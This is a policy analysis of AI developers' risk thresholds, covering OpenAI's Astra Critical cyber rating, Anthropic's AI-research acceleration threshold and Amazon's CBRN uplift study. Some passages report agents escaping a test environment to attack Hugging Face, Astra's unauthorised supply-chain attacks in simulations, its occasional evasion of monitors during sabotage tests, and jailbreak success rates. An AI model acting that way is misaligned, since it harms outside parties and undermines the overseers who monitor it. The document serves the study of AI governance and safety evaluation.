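OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they present a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

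| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole production of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

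The levels therefore differ more in the kind of danger than in the amount. A model that let criminals launch a thousand times as many attacks of a familiar type would be High, even if those attacks did more total damage than one unprecedented attack. OpenAI treats novelty separately because it considers novel cyber operations unpredictable, and so generally the most serious threat.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for a Critical model, so the framework required it to "halt further development" of any such model until it had. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

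The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed the threshold, and can ask experts for deeper studies. The group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

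### A baseline fixed in 2021

For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a novice with the model to a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is close to the science graduate in Anthropic's lower threshold.

The 2021 baseline excludes modern chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Suppose a novice's chance of making a known pathogen was 1% with the tools of 2021, is 3% with the AI models now on sale, and would be 3.2% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.2 percentage points over the 2021 tools, but only 0.2 points over the models now on sale. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, this fixed baseline prevents risk creep.

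The 2021 baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year. A trial in 2026 needs a comparison group with 2021 tools, but search engines now answer questions with AI, and the participants may have spent years learning from chatbots. The word "unlimited" also makes the measured uplift smaller, because the comparison is with a novice who has every journal and database available in 2021, which is more than most real novices had.

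OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. A series of poorly protected releases by rivals could therefore weaken OpenAI's safeguards without changing any model's classification, because the baseline for the threshold stays in 2021.

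### The open words in the cyber threshold

The cyber definitions describe what the model can do and do not name a baseline year. The first route to Critical concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker does not know about. The model must find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI does not define most of these terms.

"Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. "Hardened" presumably means better protected than the "reasonably hardened" targets in the High definition, but it could describe either an up-to-date phone with its normal protections or a bank's network with a security team watching it. "Critical systems" suggests power stations and hospitals, and OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems when it explains the danger. A web browser is not critical in that sense, although a flaw in one could expose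 billions of people.

"Without human intervention" cannot exclude all human involvement, since someone has to start the model and give it a target. It is less clear whether a person may also supply the program's source code, restart a stalled run, or tell the model that it has attacked the wrong version.

The other way a model can reach Critical is by carrying out a complete attack on hardened targets, using a novel strategy, when given "only a high level desired goal". This definition omits the words "many", "real-world" and "critical". An attack on a simulated company network could therefore count if the network was hardened and the strategy was new.

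### The same thresholds, rewritten for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI restated its thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework sorts models into three risk tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tier 1 covers weaker models, Tier 2 closely follows High, and Tier 3 copies Critical almost word for word.

The document's tiers do not fully match the laws, because it takes its figures for harm from California (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but its tiers from a framework concerned with thousands of deaths. Tier 1 for cyberattacks includes "material technical assistance" to operations that use known methods, such as a coordinated campaign against multiple organisations. Such a campaign could cause over $1 billion in damage, so a model in the lowest tier could still pose a risk that the document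 counts as systemic.

The biology tiers also leave a gap for trained attackers. Tier 1 includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts", Tier 2 concerns novices, and Tier 3 requires a novel threat or complete automation. A model that halved the time a virologist needed to make a known pathogen would not clearly fit Tier 2 or Tier 3, although the EU's Code covers malicious actors of any skill level. The published document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

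OpenAI relies on proxies, which are tests of skills that resemble part of the dangerous task. It says that some of these tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them "does not establish" that it has.

Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 100 models can coach a novice through making a pathogen. All 20 pass an exam on laboratory problems, but so do 40 of the other 80, because they can answer from textbook knowledge. Failing the exam therefore rules out the danger, but only a third of the 60 models that pass are dangerous. A company that waits for proof will add safeguards to none of those 60, while one that applies a rule-out standard will add them to all 60. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold as a precaution, without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

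### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI took that course with Astra. It made the decision shortly after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal-only research model did much of the damage, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyber capability. Astra was still in development and was not involved.

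On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests that indicated large advances in coding and cybersecurity, but gave no scores. Anthropic had applied the same "could not rule out" standard to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

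OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools, including the model's written reasoning. Many of the paused projects had not restarted by 18 August.

A better-known pause followed the Hugging Face attack, not the finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this pause as a two-week stop in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

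The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they do not, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also judged the safeguards good enough for release.

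Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. It continued some Astra work throughout August under the new controls, while its formal position was only that it could not rule out Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had described the protections it was using, so it could argue that it had met the condition for continuing. But the 2025 framework has an appendix on what the High standard involves, and a reader would expect something similar for Critical. On 18 August OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework. A list of protections that a team chooses for a model it wants to release is a weaker check than a standard written beforehand.

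### How the evidence fits the wording

The best evidence came from the attacks on real software described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 subagents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas.

Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

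These results support "without human intervention" fairly well because Astra did the research on its own, though a strict reader might object that people noticed the problem with the first browser and set a new goal.

The automated test scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit its assigned flaw and succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days in the process.

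It is less clear how to apply the word "hardened". The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in targets including a database system and a mobile device. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

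OpenAI's own success against the public version of a browser seems to contradict this. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and their test conditions also differed, since Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Irregular's difficulty grades are also imprecise, because Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

The published evidence is weakest on "many" and "critical systems". It covers a browser, an operating system and the products Irregular tested, but no power station or other industrial system. OpenAI's plain-language summary refers to "many well-protected systems", without the word "critical". On a strict reading, OpenAI declared the zero-day route met before it had shown every part of it. Declaring it too early was a safer mistake to risk than declaring it too late. The decision also had a smaller commercial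 effect than it might have, because OpenAI's framework allows it to sell a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough.

### Astra's biology rating

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, and below High for speeding up AI research. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to help decide the biology rating. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated what Astra would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer.

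| Test | Score | Score with refusals as correct | Level suggesting High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed the multiple-choice test only because of this adjustment. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 refused questions to reach the level of 48 that OpenAI had set. Counting all 16 is cautious and prevents a model from appearing safe merely because it declines to answer. OpenAI acknowledged that further laboratory trials might change the High rating.

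The evidence against a Critical rating is less complete. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level, in which a model has to predict things such as how a change to a protein affects its function. OpenAI called most of the pass marks preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. All four tests concern biological design, which is relevant to whether the model could help an expert create a novel threat. But Critical also covers a model that can produce a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human involvement, which would not require any new design.

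### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists other restrictions, including stricter isolation and encryption of the model's files.

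The public version is supposed to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and similar jailbreaks tend to fail together. Much therefore depends on the separate classifiers and account monitoring.

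Strict filters also block people who are trying to protect their systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies. OpenAI said it had deliberately started with tighter limits than it ultimately wanted and would widen access for defenders later.

### The British tests

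OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and rated it Critical for cyber as well. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of both Astra models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

AISI had designed the network to be difficult. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had gone through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat an earlier AISI network, but that network was small and weakly defended. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the new tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

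GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in computing costs. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

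The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. A model with a lower rate would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. The results provide much less information about other networks, because the model attacked the same one in every run.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results best fit the complete-attack route, which does not require a real-world target. The models attacked a hardened network without human help and found paths that AISI had not placed there.

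The test was easier than a real attack, partly because a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The runs therefore do not show that the models could have started without any access. The mistake does not undermine the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if that model had the same advantage. Real intruders often start with some access, such as a stolen password.

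The more serious limitation is that nobody was watching the network or trying to throw the models out, whereas OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include adapting to "hardened security defenses". Irregular's tests suggest that a good security team might have stopped some of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but it scored 52% on tests of evasion, against the older model's 51%. Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

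### Disputes over the ratings

Astra may not have been the first OpenAI model to deserve a Critical rating. In July the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and compromised Hugging Face's systems, without anyone telling them to. That resembles the complete-attack route, though it would not qualify if Hugging Face was not "hardened" or the strategy was not "novel". Yet OpenAI described Astra in September as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the research model behind much of the attack. The framework applies to some models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the research model had helped carry out a real attack of the kind that the later tests could only simulate.

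OpenAI responded to worries about the incident by discussing its safeguards rather than the rating. It said retrospective tests indicated that the protections on its public products would have prevented the attack. It also called Astra its most aligned model so far. In simulations based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

Outside testing has since complicated that claim. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had already added a caution to the system card on 9 September that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

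Monitoring is the backup if alignment fails, and OpenAI's own monitoring results are worrying. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The Frontier Governance Framework places a model in Tier 2 for loss of control if it can "reliably" evade detection and matches a human expert at long, complex tasks. "Sometimes" falls short of "reliably", but OpenAI has not published the rate of evasion at which it would consider a model reliable.

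The EU's Code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not yet reached. For cyber, the May 2026 table stops at Tier 3, whose description OpenAI says Astra meets. OpenAI therefore needs a fourth cyber tier, unless the fuller version it gives the EU's AI Office already contains one.

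## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for the ability to do AI research, which can be dangerous even without an attacker. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The worry is that AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then help even more, and that every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner as a result. For example, a company that needs six months to build safeguards has enough time if a biological threshold is two years away, but not if faster research brings it within three months. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, so a deceptive model could tamper with the evidence about its own safety.

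A model's ability to speed up AI research is harder to define than its ability to help with a weapon. An uplift trial would have to compare Anthropic with an identical company, with the same staff and chips, that worked for a year without AI. The pace of research also depends on much more than the model, since a company can speed it up by hiring people or buying chips.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

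Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It reached the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, described the threshold as two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, compressed into one. Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, since it could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning.

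Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

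The doubled rate must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

The second baseline excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but help from AI keeps it at its previous level. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, yet the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway loop, but if the shortage ended, the pace could double with little warning. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

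### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling productivity

The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much compute as the year before and its methods become 3 times as efficient. The combined gain is 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that fits two years of progress into one must improve 81-fold in that year, not 18-fold.

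If compute still grows only 3-fold, methods have to improve 27-fold to make up the difference. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three years of normal improvement in methods in one year.

Researchers would need to speed up even more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone does not produce equally faster discoveries. In her simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries three times as fast then takes nine times the labour. Applying her model to the policy's example gives these figures:

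| Researchers' productivity | Pace of improvement in methods | Yearly gain in capability | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3 | 81-fold | 2 |

Doubling productivity would therefore raise the overall pace by only about a fifth. Cotra thinks doubling the pace would now take perhaps a tenfold productivity gain, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

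Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence. An earlier staff survey about Mythos Preview suggested a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was, how long people spent answering it, and whether Anthropic's leaders believed the result.

### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the older threshold about entry-level researchers. The model had passed most of the automated tests that the company had used to show that a model was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

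Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that reaching that conclusion now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The report covered much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

Sixteen people is a small sample. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The risk report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed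 up research before it could fully automate it.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also says that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

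### Mythos Preview and the measured pace

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, the company's automated research tests no longer helped to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In one test, Mythos Preview made the training of a language model run 52 times as fast. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up on that task with four to eight hours of human work.

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees this time. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as happened with the previous release. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also show staff which answer their employer expects.

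The company also introduced a measure of pace, the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic compared how fast its best score had risen recently with its earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. On that evidence alone, the pace might well have doubled.

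Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gains to factors other than AI's help with research. It also relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In one example, staff asked the model to make a program faster, and the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement.

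Such failures are good evidence that a model cannot replace a researcher, but weaker evidence that it cannot speed up research, since a model that wastes some of its effort can still accelerate a team. Anthropic thought dramatic acceleration was unlikely unless models could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialised skills that would be obvious to staff. METR's findings later in the year make that argument look weaker.

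### METR's assessment

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

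METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

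METR also did a broader study, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks until the end of October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

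METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the AECI, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

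METR's tentative guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times what it had been, and other factors account for the rest. That could still meet Anthropic's threshold, because automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause of a doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

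Cotra, who did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable given the published numbers, but uncertain because the confidence interval extends well below two.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Eight days earlier, the previous version had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new version, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

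The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks broadly, which may partly explain why the news first appeared in a disclosure to investors.

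Companies have good reason to act when they expect faster progress, rather than wait for benchmark scores to show it. The scores show faster progress only after the research behind the new models is finished, so a company that waits for them may decide too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

#### What the company must now do

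Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists what the company plans to do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which it had already started by April
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
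- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined
- publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one independent outside expert

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. They include controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other companies do not.

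It is unclear whether the November decision triggers the policy's two promises to delay a model, or its duty to obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. All three apply only to "highly capable" models, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold" for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but did not name a model that had. On a literal reading, the company could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model. The promise that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop".

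Anthropic should close this gap, since under the policy the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The higher level, Critical, requires either an AI agent better than human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

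In the table above, OpenAI's High threshold corresponds to an overall pace of about 1.2, if an assistant roughly doubles what a researcher can do. Anthropic's threshold is a pace of 2, and the speed test for OpenAI's Critical threshold is a pace of 5. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would be well past High but far from Critical on speed.

Yet in September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High. That rating would be hard to defend if its researchers gained close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic. OpenAI may be getting less help from its models, or it may be reading "engineer" strictly. A model that writes code very quickly but cannot manage a vague, week-long project might not count as a mid-career engineer, however much time it saves.

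Google DeepMind has separate levels for automation and acceleration. In its 2025 framework, a model reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. It reached the acceleration level if its use had "substantially" accelerated AI progress from historical rates. The acceleration level resembles Anthropic's test but has no number, so Google DeepMind has to decide whether 1.5 or 2 times the historical pace is substantial. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching either level by the end of 2027.

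### What an outsider can check

Anyone can estimate the pace of past progress from public benchmark scores, but the estimate may be out of date because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the data on internal models rules out the view that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Someone looking only at public models, he says, could still argue for that view.

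The cause of an acceleration is harder to check. METR published its estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but could not publish its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

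Anthropic's forecasts for future models are the hardest part to check because they are redacted, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The public therefore cannot judge whether the November decision was well founded.

An outsider with METR's access can also compare what a company says publicly with what it believes privately, which is how the gap between the two versions of the August report became known. This comparison matters most when a company says that it has *not* met the threshold. Declaring the threshold met too early brings extra duties, but a company that privately expects a doubling and denies it could avoid those duties for months before benchmark results showed the denial was false.

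Companies could make their expectations easier to check by giving a reviewer dated, numerical forecasts. Anthropic might predict, for example, that its index will rise 2.2 times as fast as the baseline over the next six months. The reviewer could later score the forecast and publish the result without revealing anything about the research. The score would come too late to correct the original decision, but if a company's forecasts were consistently too low, reviewers would have reason to distrust the next one. Outside forecasts are not a reliable substitute, since METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

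Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and see METR's full report. Officials could then examine the forecasts confidentially, without giving competitors the information that Anthropic redacted.

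## Putting a number on "material uplift"

Most thresholds describe the amount of uplift only with an adjective, such as Amazon's "material". In July 2026, Amazon researchers published a numerical rule for what counts as material. They also reported a study in which 527 people planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI model in the study gave expert-level instruction in all four fields but material uplift in only one.

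### Amazon's wording

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has a single threshold for CBRN weapons. A model crosses it if it can provide "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives material uplift and would enable someone who is not an expert in the subject to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The framework has no figure for "material" and no success rate for "reliably".

If a model crosses the threshold, Amazon promises not to release it without appropriate safeguards. The team that ran the tests reports the result to senior executives, who approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

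The baseline is other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. It changes over time and could include a rival's chatbot, which would allow the "risk creep" described earlier. Amazon's researchers used a stricter comparison in their study, where the people without the model had the internet and a traditional search engine, but no AI.

### Who counts as a non-expert

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a maximum level of training for participants in each field, and a minimum in every field except nuclear. They worked with Nemesys Insights, a contractor whose staff are among the paper's authors. Biology participants must have passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, and could be studying for a biology degree but could not have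 finished it. The chemical and radiological fields had similar limits. Nuclear participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

The researchers excluded people with no training because such people could not act on a model's instructions. They excluded people with more training because those people could already plan an attack, and argued that including them would inflate the measured uplift. This last argument is weak because a comparison group with the same training would have the same advantage, and subtracting that group's results would remove it.

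The upper limit may also leave some of the danger unmeasured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's lower threshold describes people like recent biology graduates, but they would have been too qualified for the biology part of Amazon's study.

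### Writing and grading the plans

Each participant played a fictional attacker with a limited budget and an assigned target. In three of the fields, the attacker's goal was at least 100 casualties, which is closer to California's figure of 50 than to OpenAI's thousands. However, the radiological scenario counted people exposed to dangerous radiation as casualties whether or not they died.

In the nuclear scenario, by contrast, participants planned how to obtain and smuggle nuclear material, but not how to build or use a weapon, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone "produce and deploy" one.

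The researchers divided the participants in each field into three groups of roughly 45:

- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

This design measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans written with the model and first-day plans written without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second.

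The second comparison cannot separate the model's help from the effect of extra time. The crossover group spent four more hours on its plans, and people usually improve a plan when they return to it. The study had no comparison group that revised its plans with only a search engine.

At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan. The operational experts had backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, policing or intelligence. If two grades were far apart, another expert joined. The graders did not know who had used the model, and staff removed remarks from the plans that would have revealed it.

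The technical experts scored each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, assuming the earlier stages had worked. The operational experts judged whether the attacker could carry out each stage without the authorities stopping him. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

### The rule for "material"

The rule combines two tests that people often confuse. One is statistical significance, which concerns whether a difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers calculate how often they would see a difference at least as large as theirs if the model had no effect. By convention, they call the result significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time.

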